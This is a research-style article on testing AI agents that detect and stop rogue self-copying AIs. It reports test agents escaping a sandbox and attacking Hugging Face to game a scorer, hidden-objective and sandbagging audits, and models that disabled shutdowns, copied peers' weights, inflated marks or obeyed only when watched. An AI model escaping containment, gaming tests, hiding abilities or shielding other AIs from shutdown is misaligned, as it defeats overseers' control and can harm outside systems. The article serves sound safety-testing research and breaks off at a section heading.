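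Red-team replicators are the most realistic plants because they actually copy themselves. Liu and colleagues test whether models can set up a complete working copy on another machine without human help, and their 2026 version adds a scenario where the model is constantly threatened with termination. These experiments measure what the replicator can do. A test of an enforcer would run a similar agent in a closed network and assign the enforcer to stop it.

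A replicator might copy the model's weights, which can be very large, or only the much smaller program that sends requests to a model hosted elsewhere. The smaller program can spread faster. Testers can disable every copy of it at once by cutting off access to the hosted model, but copies that carry their own weights would keep running.

The testers have authorised the replicator, so strictly speaking it isn't rogue, and an enforcer that found records of the test would be right to leave it alone. Testers solve this problem by making the copying unauthorised within the scenario. The fictional customer's contract and settings don't permit it, and the enforcer can read both.

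### Innocent lookalikes and temptations

Testers who concentrate on building convincing rogues may forget to plant innocent lookalikes too. These could include backup software, an authorised security scan or another company's enforcer, as well as a customer's system that copies itself under heavy load. Whether a lookalike is really innocent depends on both what it is permitted to do and what it does, and its behaviour can change if it runs on a real AI model.

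Hard tasks seem to make agents more likely to overstep. In the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped, the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed while breaking the rules. An innocent lookalike should therefore have a task that it can complete and a way to report failure. If it oversteps anyway, an enforcer that stops it is right to do so, but a scorer who relied on the original label would record the stop as wrongful.

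Testers can also plant a honeypot for the enforcer itself, to see whether it misuses the considerable powers it needs. They could leave an administrator's password in a log that it has to read, or put a customer's private files next to the evidence. They could also offer it a command that shuts down a whole building when shutting down one machine would be enough. The enforcer's written limits determine what counts as misuse, so the test is unfair if those limits are vague. For example, an enforcer told to use "any available means" has not clearly overstepped by using the password. The test should also include a permitted way to finish the job.

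A false claim of authority would make another good honeypot. During the July break-in, one of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation. An enforcer might respond the same way if an agent with no authority over it urged it to shut down an innocent customer.

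### Checking the labels

The antivirus industry checks that each sample works before counting it, a practice worth copying. Securelist's *AMTSO documents revisited* explains that this check, called validation, covers only whether samples are functional, not whether they are relevant or correctly classified. AMTSO's *Suggested Methods for the Validation of Samples* (2009) gives some minimal checks for Windows programs, such as a valid starting point and a file that isn't too short. Testers might validate a replicator by showing in a sealed network that it can make a copy and that the copy can make another. This would avoid counting models that refuse to copy themselves or whose copies never start.

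Validation before the test can't catch errors that arise during it. Agents with identical instructions may behave very differently. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, while some others read the messages and refused to take part. A tester who gave the whole group one label would have been wrong about hundreds of agents. It is safer to label each run by what the agent did in it.

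A real rogue agent may also turn up during a test in a working data centre. If the enforcer shuts down an agent that the testers didn't plant, they don't know whether to count it as a catch or a wrongful action. Material left over from earlier tests can also interfere. On 19 July agents from a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Testers can wipe the environment between runs and label unexplained cases "invalid" until somebody has investigated them. AMTSO's first principles similarly used the labels "malicious", "not malicious" and "invalid", according to *Malware testing gains some structure*.

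### How dangerous should a test virus be?

People who test antivirus software have planted self-copying code for decades, and they have argued at length about how dangerous it should be. The EICAR test file is at the safe end of the range. Antivirus researchers created it in the early 1990s as a string of 68 typed characters that a helpdesk worker could read to a customer over the telephone. It cannot copy itself, and when run, it only prints a short message. By agreement, most antivirus products treat it as a virus. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* (2006) compares using real viruses for testing to setting fire to the office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works.

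According to AMTSO, the EICAR file, a harmless file used to test virus scanners, shows that a scanner is installed and running but not that it can detect any real virus. An equivalent file for enforcers would be good for checking that an enforcer is switched on and that its alerts reach somebody, but it would have almost no value as a measure of the catch rate.

The EICAR file also made it possible to disguise real malware. One worm's code began with the file's 68 characters, and many products reported it as the harmless test file. In 2003 EICAR tightened the definition so that only a little blank space could follow those characters. Similarly, if an enforcer learned to ignore any agent that carried a tester's mark, a real rogue could copy the mark.

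In 2006 the American magazine Consumer Reports created 5,500 new variants from six categories of known viruses and ran 12 antivirus products against them in a laboratory, according to Virus Bulletin's *Test company creates malware* (2006). At the time antivirus products depended heavily on lists of known viruses, and the magazine wanted to know how they would handle viruses not yet listed. Its publisher told Datamation that prediction mattered because updates to the lists are never instantaneous.

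The antivirus companies were furious. Sunbelt Blog's *McAfee sheds doubt on Consumer Reports review* lists the objections of Igor Muttik, a researcher at McAfee, who said that new viruses can leak and that the testers couldn't know whether theirs resembled the ones people would meet in real life. Virus Bulletin's consultant saw no need for new viruses when criminals were already writing so many. But the research director of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, called the method fair and rigorous. Harley (2006) replied in *AV Testing SANS virus creation* with a sarcastic open letter.

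Within weeks Consumer Reports was criticized for the opposite mistake. Virus Bulletin's *More ConsumerReports complaints* (2006) says that Consumer Reports had tested anti-spyware products with a simulator called Spycar and apparently no real spyware. Spycar imitates the behaviour of running spyware, but Consumer Reports had used it to test scans that don't look at running behaviour. eWeek's column *The Malware Testing Standards Problem* says that both tests would have been more useful with real samples as well. That seems right, and it also applies to enforcers. Testers who use several kinds of plant can see whether the results agree.

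In its first principles, AMTSO told testers not to create new malware simply for testing. AMTSO's *Issues Involved in the "Creation" of Samples for Testing* (2009) covers the additional problems that arise when they do. AMTSO argued that testers don't need to create malware because so much real malware is available. By 2016, virus laboratories were seeing tens or even hundreds of thousands of new malicious programs a day. A tester could measure how well a product detects new viruses, without creating any, by freezing its updates and trying it on viruses that appeared afterwards.

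Testers of AI enforcers have no large supply of real cases to use. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. These are useful but far too few and varied to replace planted cases. Medeiros Nunes de Castro and Aycock (2013), in *Sample creation not considered harmful*, had already complained that testing standards favour existing malware and offer little guidance for new kinds of technology. The case for making test samples is therefore stronger for AI rogues than it was for viruses. A leak would also be more dangerous, because a rogue agent can study its surroundings and look for a way out, which a virus from 2006 couldn't do.

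### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident showed that agents under test can escape their test environment and attack real systems. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit weaknesses in software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI (2026) reports that each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. But the agents could install software through a shared internal service that could reach the internet. They found flaws in the service and used it to exchange messages and later to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face's production systems, using further software flaws and login details that other people had accidentally exposed.

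The agents did this to cheat on the test. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to understand how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents already had the string of text they needed to pass the test, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the break-in didn't help them.

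Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and read the transcripts largely with the help of AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so their counts are estimates. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from their report. There is little reason to doubt the basic facts, though, because Hugging Face had found from more than 17,000 recorded events that an autonomous system of AI agents was behind the attack before it knew whose agents they were.

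OpenAI's account includes several earlier warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to ExploitGym, but they decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that someone has taken over the shared service, and they take it offline |
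| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in and says it has told law enforcement |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and blocks ExploitGym |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the model |

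Staff had the chance to stop the test in June. The people who handled the July outage didn't know how important the message board was. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but they weren't running on this test. The company says the system it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

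Other tests also went wrong in 2026, and Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared them for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta connected their tests to the internet by accident, and the UK's AI Security Institute allowed internet access on purpose. Martin said they all lacked monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." But monitoring may not be enough. By September, AI labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

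A team testing an enforcer could reduce the risk by choosing a weaker model for its replicator or giving it stricter instructions. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, a hacking test, could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get. But a weak or well-behaved replicator is a poor stand-in for a dangerous rogue, so testers who want realism will need to rely on containment.

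### Containing a live replicator

The most important safeguard is to leave the replicator no route to the internet, including indirect routes through shared services. After the incident, OpenAI moved risky code into stronger sandboxes and put two independent layers of network controls around them, so that one flaw would not be enough to escape. If the enforcer relies on a model hosted elsewhere, the replicator might escape through the enforcer's connection. It might also steal the enforcer's administrator rights. The safest arrangement is to run both agents' models inside the closed network. However, this removes traffic that would help an enforcer find a real rogue, which would probably rent computers, download tools and contact outside services. Testers can build imitation websites and cloud providers, but a capable agent may notice that they are fake.

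Every copy should also have an expiry time. Putting the timer in the replicator's own code is risky, because the replicator might remove it or fail to pass it on. Machines that switch themselves off and credentials that stop working are more reliable. Expiry makes it impossible to test an enforcer against a rogue that stays hidden for weeks. It also makes a passive enforcer look effective if the scorer doesn't check why the copies disappeared, so expired copies should count as misses.

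A cap on the number of copies limits the damage but hides the difference between a slow enforcer and a very slow one. Suppose a replicator starts as one copy, doubles every ten minutes, and is capped at 64 copies. It reaches the cap after an hour. An enforcer that takes three hours to respond would still face only 64 copies in the test, but outside it would face about 262,000 (2 to the power of 18) if the rogue could find enough machines. The time to detection is therefore more informative than the number of copies.

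Somebody should keep a register of every planted agent, listing the machines it may use and a person to call at any hour. Hugging Face had no way to look up whether its attacker was part of a test. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that five days passed between Hugging Face's public disclosure and OpenAI's announcement, and that it was then unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Hugging Face's records contained the name of an OpenAI machine, so a register open to outsiders might have settled the matter sooner. But the enforcer must not be able to read the register, and the planted agents can't carry a visible mark. The more people who can consult the register, the more likely the answers are to leak.

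A stop order only works if someone is monitoring the test. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its most serious alerts would go to staff at any hour, and that staff should pause the activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This monitoring takes substantial compute, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A stop order also has to reach every copy. For example, nine days after it blocked the test, OpenAI found a version of the model that it still had to shut down. Testers could rehearse the shutdown with harmless scripted agents before they release anything that can copy itself.

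Stopping a test early can distort the score, because testers are most likely to stop it when the replicator is winning. Suppose an enforcer catches the replicator in 40 of 50 trials and misses it in 4, and the testers halt the other 6 because the copies are spreading too fast. The catch rate is 91% if they leave out those 6 trials and 80% if they count them as misses.

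## How well have AI systems done at finding planted rogues?

The closest evidence comes from audits and detection tests. In an audit, investigators examine an AI model to find out whether someone trained it to pursue a hidden aim. In a detection test, a program or a group of AI agents tries to spot the bad agent among ordinary ones. Neither task is quite the same as an enforcer's job, and people did most of the searching in some of the audits, so any conclusion about enforcers is an inference.

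The experiments also differ in ways that make their scores hard to compare. Only some include innocent cases, which are needed to measure how often a searcher makes false accusations. Most of the searchers knew there was something to find, which an enforcer wouldn't know during routine monitoring. Some of the planted rogues were trained to keep their secret, while others did their damage openly.

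### The first auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern for later audits. A red team at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim, and four other teams investigated it without knowing the aim.

The aim had to do with reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. The red team made up 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher marks if they contain chocolate. It trained the model on fake articles and research papers about these mistakes, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model began to exploit the other five without being rewarded for it, along with new ones that it read about in a news story. The red team concluded that it had planted a general aim of pleasing reward models, rather than 47 separate habits. Anyone who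 plants a trained rogue needs to check its behavior in cases that weren't rewarded in training. The red team also trained the model to keep quiet about its aim.

| Team | What it could use | Researcher-hours | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's weights and training data | 1.5 | Found the aim |
| 2 | The model's weights and training data | 31 | Found the aim |
| 3 | The same, but without one kind of tool for reading the model's internal activity | 10 | Found the aim |
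| 4 | Conversations with the model | More than 70 | Did not find it |

The three successful teams all succeeded by finding the fake documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the documents in one part of the training data. On the fastest team, a single researcher finished in 90 minutes.

Team 4 had no access to the model's training data. It noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but it couldn't narrow down the possible explanations, and it identified less than 15% of the planted behaviours. Its members came from outside Anthropic, and the teams varied in size and experience, so access may not account for the whole difference in results. Still, a cloud provider's enforcer would probably be in Team 4's position or a worse one, because it wouldn't normally have the training data for its customers' models.

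An accident helped Team 3. The AI model that wrote the fake documents used certain names unusually often, including "Carlos Mendoza". The team saw that name in one set of training data, searched for it in another and found a fake document. Marks and colleagues think the team would have succeeded anyway, because it was about to search for "reward model". But the accident shows that a planted case can carry traces of how the testers made it, which a real rogue wouldn't have.

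The game had only one model, and it was guilty. The teams had instructions to look for concerning behaviour, so a team that suspected every model would have done no worse. Their success shows that people can work out what is wrong with a model when they know that something is, but it doesn't show whether they could tell a guilty model from an innocent one.

### An AI investigator with ten guesses

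People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI investigator that could start afresh each time, and ran it more than 11,000 times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They trained four models for each behaviour, combining two methods of teaching it with two methods of discouraging the model from confessing.

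The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model that newer models now outperform. It questioned a model and then listed ten guesses about that model's hidden behaviour. Another AI model judged whether any of the guesses was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its runs using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many varied prompts and return all the answers at once. Other tools lowered the success rate. One meant to make the models more honest cut it to 22.3%, partly because models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads.

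How the models were trained mattered as much as which tools the investigator used. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Differences in how readily the models confessed probably explain part of the gap. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models taught from documents initially confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models taught from example conversations in response to about 9%. The more effective method of training against confession reduced both figures to about 2% or less. Nobody knows which group is most like a real rogue, so a test that used only one group could misjudge the investigator's success rate by a factor of two.

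The most important finding for testing enforcers is what Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". They also ran the tools without the investigator and checked whether the output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the investigator.

One reason is that the investigator neglected its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered a tool for continuing raw text, it never used the tool. Tools could also distract it. When it had summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program, it questioned the model only about a third as often. It then got better at spotting models that agreed with users' mistakes (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but worse at spotting models that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). The investigator also sometimes misread the right evidence. Petri's summaries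 directly described some models growing more excitable as a conversation went on, but the investigator took this for sycophancy.

An enforcer could make the same mistakes with its alarms and logs. A component that reliably spots rogues when tested alone won't raise the catch rate if the enforcer never reads its reports, so testers would need to score the whole system as well as its parts.

AuditBench's success rate is not a catch rate, though. Naming a model's exact behaviour is harder than deciding that something is wrong with it, but having ten guesses makes the task easier. Every model had a planted behaviour and the investigator knew this, so it would presumably have made ten guesses even about a model that had none.

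### Three saboteurs and two innocents

Anthropic also tested the audit it gives its own models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work. They trained three copies to sabotage the company and, this time, included two benign models for comparison. When asked in a test to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur rewrote the monitor so that it could no longer detect anything, then reported that it was fixed. The saboteurs were not trained to fool an audit.

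Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions and wrote a report on each model. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results. Bowman classified all five models correctly, giving each of the three saboteurs a more than 97% chance of being guilty and each of the two innocent models less than 50%. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32, or one time in ten if the guesser knew that there were three saboteurs. Luck probably doesn't explain the result, because Bowman had found clear examples of sabotage by all three, but the test involved only one skilled person and five models.

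Without Bowman's help, Petri's reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri's summaries of individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the evidence against the other two got lost when Petri combined thousands of transcripts into one report and a set of average scores. If a model commits sabotage in 20 transcripts out of 2,000, its average score hardly changes. Bowman caught the other two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for bad behaviour.

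An enforcer that watches an agent for weeks would have a similar problem, since a rogue may behave normally nearly all the time. The enforcer could judge each agent by its worst behavior instead of its average, but innocent agents sometimes behave badly too. In one transcript, a benign model acting as a monitor gave a plainly false report. Bowman couldn't find any other clear examples of sabotage by that model and left his estimate that it was a rogue below 50%. An enforcer that acted on the first sign of sabotage would have shut the model down.

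The choice of innocents also affected the score. The two benign models behaved more erratically than the Claude models Anthropic releases, so the saboteurs stood out less. Treutlein and colleagues say that Petri would have succeeded on its own if the comparison had been with the released version of Sonnet 4.5. The same auditor could therefore have caught one of the three saboteurs or all of them, depending on which innocents the testers picked.

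### Models that hid their abilities

The searchers did worst in a game at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared two models that sandbagged and three that didn't. Three or four people, helped by AI tools, had to work out which ones were sandbagging.

The sandbaggers did badly on certain tests unless their input contained a secret trigger, which the red team called a password. The red team could therefore confirm that a model was sandbagging by comparing its scores with and without the password. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. To count as innocent, a model had to have lost no more than five points on any test during its preparation.

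In the first round, the searchers had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different instructions and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table gives the probability they assigned to each model sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
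| Oak | Sandbagger on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent, a small model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first round the searchers caught one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three innocent models. They recommended Cedar, a sandbagger, as the only model fit to deploy. Accusing all five models would have given them two correct answers instead of one. Their correct accusation, against Oak, was also shaky, because they were most suspicious of it on a reasoning test where it wasn't sandbagging. In the second round they caught Cedar and cleared Maple but missed Oak. Their stated confidence was probably exaggerated, since winning required at least 90% for a guilty model and at most 50% for an innocent one.

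The red team had chosen innocent models that would look guilty. One of them, Yew, was a small model padded with layers that did nothing. The searchers already had the unpadded version as an example of an innocent model, but because Yew seemed larger, they expected it to perform better and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious. The AI tools made similar errors. An agent that compared transcripts for the searchers noted that Baobab's score on a science test, 49.9%, was close to 50%, and took this as a sign that Baobab was adjusting its performance. An enforcer that expects to find rogues might misread innocent behaviour in the same way.

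Cedar's wrong answers looked like the honest mistakes of a weaker model, so its transcripts contained nothing incriminating. Probes of its internal activity picked up signs of deception, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the searchers didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

They did find that training a model on a single correct answer to a test was a good way to undo sandbagging. This restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, although the researchers confirmed it for Oak only after the game because the searchers had run out of time. The method was less useful for identifying sandbaggers, because innocent models sometimes improved too. One innocent model, Baobab, gained 10 points on the science test, and the searchers went on suspecting it. So it may be easier to stop a rogue than to identify it. For example, a cloud provider could make every agent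 renew its permission to run, which might stop some rogues that its enforcer hadn't noticed.

Taylor and colleagues had earlier run a practice game with simpler models. The searchers caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the three innocent models. They had 40 person-hours, a quarter of what they had in the first round of the real game, so the better result came from easier models, not more effort. The two games together involved only ten models and one group of searchers, so neither result gives a reliable error rate.

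### Detectors facing scripted attacks

Detectors have scored much higher when the planted agents followed a script. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested a detector called AcMAS on groups of AI agents that solved problems together. They compromised up to 40% of the agents in a group by putting false information into their instructions, their tools' output or their memories.

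Whenever an agent responds, AcMAS takes a long list of numbers from the last layer of the agent's model. These numbers represent the model's internal state. AcMAS compares the list with an average from agents behaving normally. The divergence is δ = 1 − *h* · *μ*, where *h* is the agent's list, scaled to length one, and *μ* is that average. If the two point in nearly the same direction, δ is small. AcMAS flags the agent when δ is above 0.12.

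Across five kinds of task, AcMAS caught 92–95% of the compromised agents and wrongly flagged 4–7% of the others. The strongest rival method, which is based on the pattern of messages between agents, wrongly flagged 20–26% when the agents worked in sync and 45–50% when each worked at its own pace. The tests included plenty of innocent agents, so these figures measure the ability to tell compromised agents from innocent ones. But even at a 5% error rate, AcMAS would wrongly flag about four agents every time it checked a group of 80 innocent ones.

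The conditions also suited the detector. Xu and colleagues tuned the threshold on a separate set of examples and calculated the average from normal agents. AcMAS performed worse on a new kind of task, but recovered after they added some normal examples from it. The attacks imitated ordinary queries but didn't adapt to the detector, and the researchers leave adaptive attackers for future work. AcMAS also needs access to a model's internal activity, which a cloud provider may not have for its customers' agents.

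AcMAS can also respond to a suspect agent by pushing its internal state back towards the normal average, whereas the rival method removes the agent. In a task where each of five agents had a specialised role, groups finished 96% of jobs with AcMAS and 68% with the rival method, counting jobs as finished whether or not the answers were right. Removing an agent can therefore do a lot of damage if other agents depend on it, even when the enforcer has correctly identified a rogue.

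The shadow AI detector that Canale and Soulis tested against behavioural twins follows fixed rules, so its results are not evidence about an AI model's judgement. Its perfect score depended on counting an agent as caught if the detector found it in most runs. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. When the researchers repeated the tests with administrator rights, the detector caught 11 of the 12. The tests also included only nine harmless workloads. Even if these were a random sample, zero errors in nine would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 34%.

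Canale and Soulis say that the perfect score overstates how well their detector works. An earlier version wrongly flagged one of the harmless workloads, and they corrected the detector before testing it on the same workload again. They also scanned the agents within seconds of starting them, whereas in normal use the detector runs once an hour.

An AI coding agent ran the tests in their experiment, and in an early run the detector attributed a planted program to that agent. The agent had in fact launched the program, but the experiment counted this answer as wrong, so the researchers had to start the planted programs in a different way. Testers of an enforcer could easily have the same trouble if they use AI agents to set up their cases.

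### Agents looking for a rogue among themselves

In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) had AI models play Werewolf, a party game for eight players. Two players are secretly werewolves, and the other six try to vote them out. One of the six is a seer, who can learn another player's role each night, and another is a doctor, who can protect somebody from the werewolves. In some games, the researchers secretly gave one player a new aim, either to survive regardless of what happened to its team or to make its own team lose.

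The villagers won about 71% of normal games, but their win rate fell by as much as 57 percentage points when a rogue seer worked against them. The researchers asked every player twice during each day's debate whether there was a rogue. More than 90% of the time, players whose own aims had not been changed said there was no rogue, and this held for every model, role and aim.

In games with a rogue, players named a suspect, not necessarily the right one, in fewer than 10% of their answers. The paper doesn't give separate figures for the games without a rogue, so the rate of false accusations is unknown.

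The werewolves made good innocent lookalikes. They lie throughout the game, but the rules allow it, and the players were told in the question that a werewolf playing normally was not a rogue. The players therefore had to distinguish permitted deception from unpermitted deception, much as an enforcer has to distinguish authorised copying from unauthorised copying.

The players may have lacked the evidence to find the rogues. The rogues' secret choices changed a great deal. A doctor played by the Qwen model protected itself 5.7% of the time in normal games and 38% of the time when its only aim was to survive. But the other players couldn't see these choices, and what the rogues said in the debates sounded much the same as in normal games. An enforcer that could read records of what agents did, as well as what they said, might do better. The experiment also can't rule out that the players were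 reluctant to accuse another AI.

AI agents can also be too quick to accuse. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes an informal game in the AI Village, where a dozen agents, each with its own computer, share a group chat. The agents had to build a computer game together. Each day they rolled dice in secret, and any agent that rolled a one became a saboteur and had to slip references to eggs into the computer game. The others could vote out any agent they suspected.

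Of the six models that Tekofsky lists as saboteurs, four were caught and two eventually got an egg into the game undetected. One of the four was easy to catch because it had announced its plan in the group chat. The agents also voted out GPT-5, which was never a saboteur. Technical problems had made it quiet, and the others found this suspicious. DeepSeek-V3.2 then claimed to see the word "EGG" in the pattern of blank spaces in a script by GPT-5, and every other agent went along with this. One informal game can't establish an error rate, but it shows that asking several AI agents to approve a shutdown won't protect an innocent agent if they all defer to the first accuser.

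### Why some scores are high and others low

| Experiment | Innocents | Did the searchers know of a plant? | Was the rogue hiding? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | None | Yes | Yes | 3 of 4 teams found the aim |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | None | Yes | Yes | 22–58% of runs succeeded, depending on the tool |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 2 models | Yes | Not from audits | A person with AI help got 5 of 5 right; the AI alone exposed 1 of 3 saboteurs |
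| Taylor and colleagues | 3 models | Yes | Yes | 1 of 5 right, then 2 of 5 |
| Xu and colleagues | Uncompromised agents | Does not apply (fixed method) | Disguised, but did not adapt | 92–95% caught, 4–7% wrongly flagged |
| Canale and Soulis | 9 workloads | Does not apply (fixed rules) | Mostly not | 12 of 12 caught, 0 of 9 wrongly flagged |
| Fauchard and colleagues | The other players | They knew it was possible | Yes | "No rogue" in over 90% of answers |
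| Tekofsky | The other agents | They knew it was possible | Yes, some clumsily | 4 of 6 models caught, 1 innocent voted out |

A detector's 95% catch rate on scripted attacks is consistent with an investigator finding a hidden aim in only 35% of its attempts. To catch a rogue, a searcher has to be looking when the rogue does something revealing and recognise what it sees. A scripted rogue does something revealing in every test, so the score measures only recognition. A detector that recognises 95% of the harmful acts it sees will catch 95% of rogues that always act during the test, but only about 29% of rogues that act in three tests out of ten (0.95 × 0.3).

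AuditBench includes both situations in one experiment. The investigator reliably found flattery just by talking to the models, because a flattering model flatters in nearly every answer. It rarely found the models that praised only Anthropic's researchers, since it had no particular reason to pose as one. With a tool that revealed the connection between the praise and these researchers, it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on some of the same models, so it could evidently recognise the behaviour once it had that clue.

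The searchers also had different tasks. AcMAS only has to decide whether an agent's internal state is far from normal, while an auditor has to think of the right explanation among a huge number of possible ones, and may fail to do so even with the evidence in hand. In one AuditBench case, the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests. One tool pointed to programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

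Knowing how normal agents behave also helps. Xu and colleagues had examples of normal agents at work. The searchers in the sandbagging game had one small innocent model for comparison, and they drew wrong conclusions from it about the other models, because different innocent models improved in response to different instructions.

An enforcer would probably meet both kinds of rogue. An agent that is copying itself has to start programs and use other machines, so it leaves traces much as the scripted agents did. An enforcer might well notice these, but would still find it hard to tell whether the copying was permitted. A rogue that behaves normally while it waits for an opportunity is more like a model with a hidden aim, and an enforcer that did very well at catching agents as they copied themselves could miss most rogues of this kind.

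## Will an AI enforcer act against another AI?

An enforcer can find a rogue and still leave it running. The cloud provider's records then look the same as if the enforcer had missed the rogue, because no shutdown appears in either case. But an enforcer that overlooks rogues may need better logs, while one that spares them may need clearer instructions or a different underlying model.

The catch rate is the share of rogues that the enforcer detects, multiplied by the share of detected rogues that it stops. An enforcer that detects 80% of rogues and stops 60% of those has a catch rate of 48%, and so does one that detects 50% and stops 96% of those. Testers can only tell these two apart if they record detection and action separately.

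### Models that protected other models

The main reason to worry that an AI enforcer might spare another AI comes from an experiment in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave AI models office tasks that would lead to another AI's shutdown if done faithfully. Nobody told the models to protect the other AI, which the researchers call the peer, but every model tested sometimes did.

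Reports differ on where the study appeared. AlgeriaTech's *The Experiment That Shook AI Safety* says *Science* published it on 2 April 2026. Rogelberg's *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (2026) called it a working paper a day later, and the International Conference on Machine Learning lists it as a poster for its 2026 meeting. The conference's own listing is better evidence, so the attribution to *Science* is probably a mistake. Early coverage also describes seven models, but the conference abstract names eight, adding Claude Opus 4.5.

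According to the supplement to *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, each model worked for a fictional company called OpenBrain. It had a peer with the same family name, as in "Gemini Agent 1" and "Gemini Agent 2". A memory file described the results of 47 rounds of trust games with the peer and included a trust score for the peer of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

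In some tasks the model graded the peer's finances or marked 20 of its answers, and a poor result meant shutdown. In others it could change the setting that controlled shutdowns, or had to clear a server that held the peer's weights. The researchers counted four kinds of resistance:

| What the model did | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|
| Inflated the peer's marks | Share of runs with inflated marks, minus the share when nobody had mentioned a shutdown |
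| Disabled the shutdown setting | Share of runs |
| Obeyed only when watched | Share of runs in which it skipped the shutdown when told nobody was monitoring, minus the share when told somebody was |
| Copied the peer's weights to another server | Share of runs |

The subtraction in the first row matters because some models may simply be generous markers.

Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown setting for a trusted peer in 99.7% of runs, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process. The Slop, a less reliable source, puts Haiku's highest refusal rate at 22.4%. GPT-5.2, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 also protected peers. All the models gave some protection even to peers with low trust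 scores, though less than to trusted ones.

An enforcer that openly refused to act against a rogue would be much less dangerous than one that secretly refused, because the provider could pass the case to a person. If the enforcer quietly marked the rogue as harmless, nobody would have a reason to look at the case again.

These rates don't apply directly to enforcers, because the peers had lost money or answered questions badly, not gone rogue. A model might protect a peer that performed badly but stop one that was breaking into computers. The experiment shows that some models will disobey instructions in order to keep another AI running, but how often they would do so for an AI that was causing harm is still unknown.

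### Solidarity, caution or a cue in the prompt

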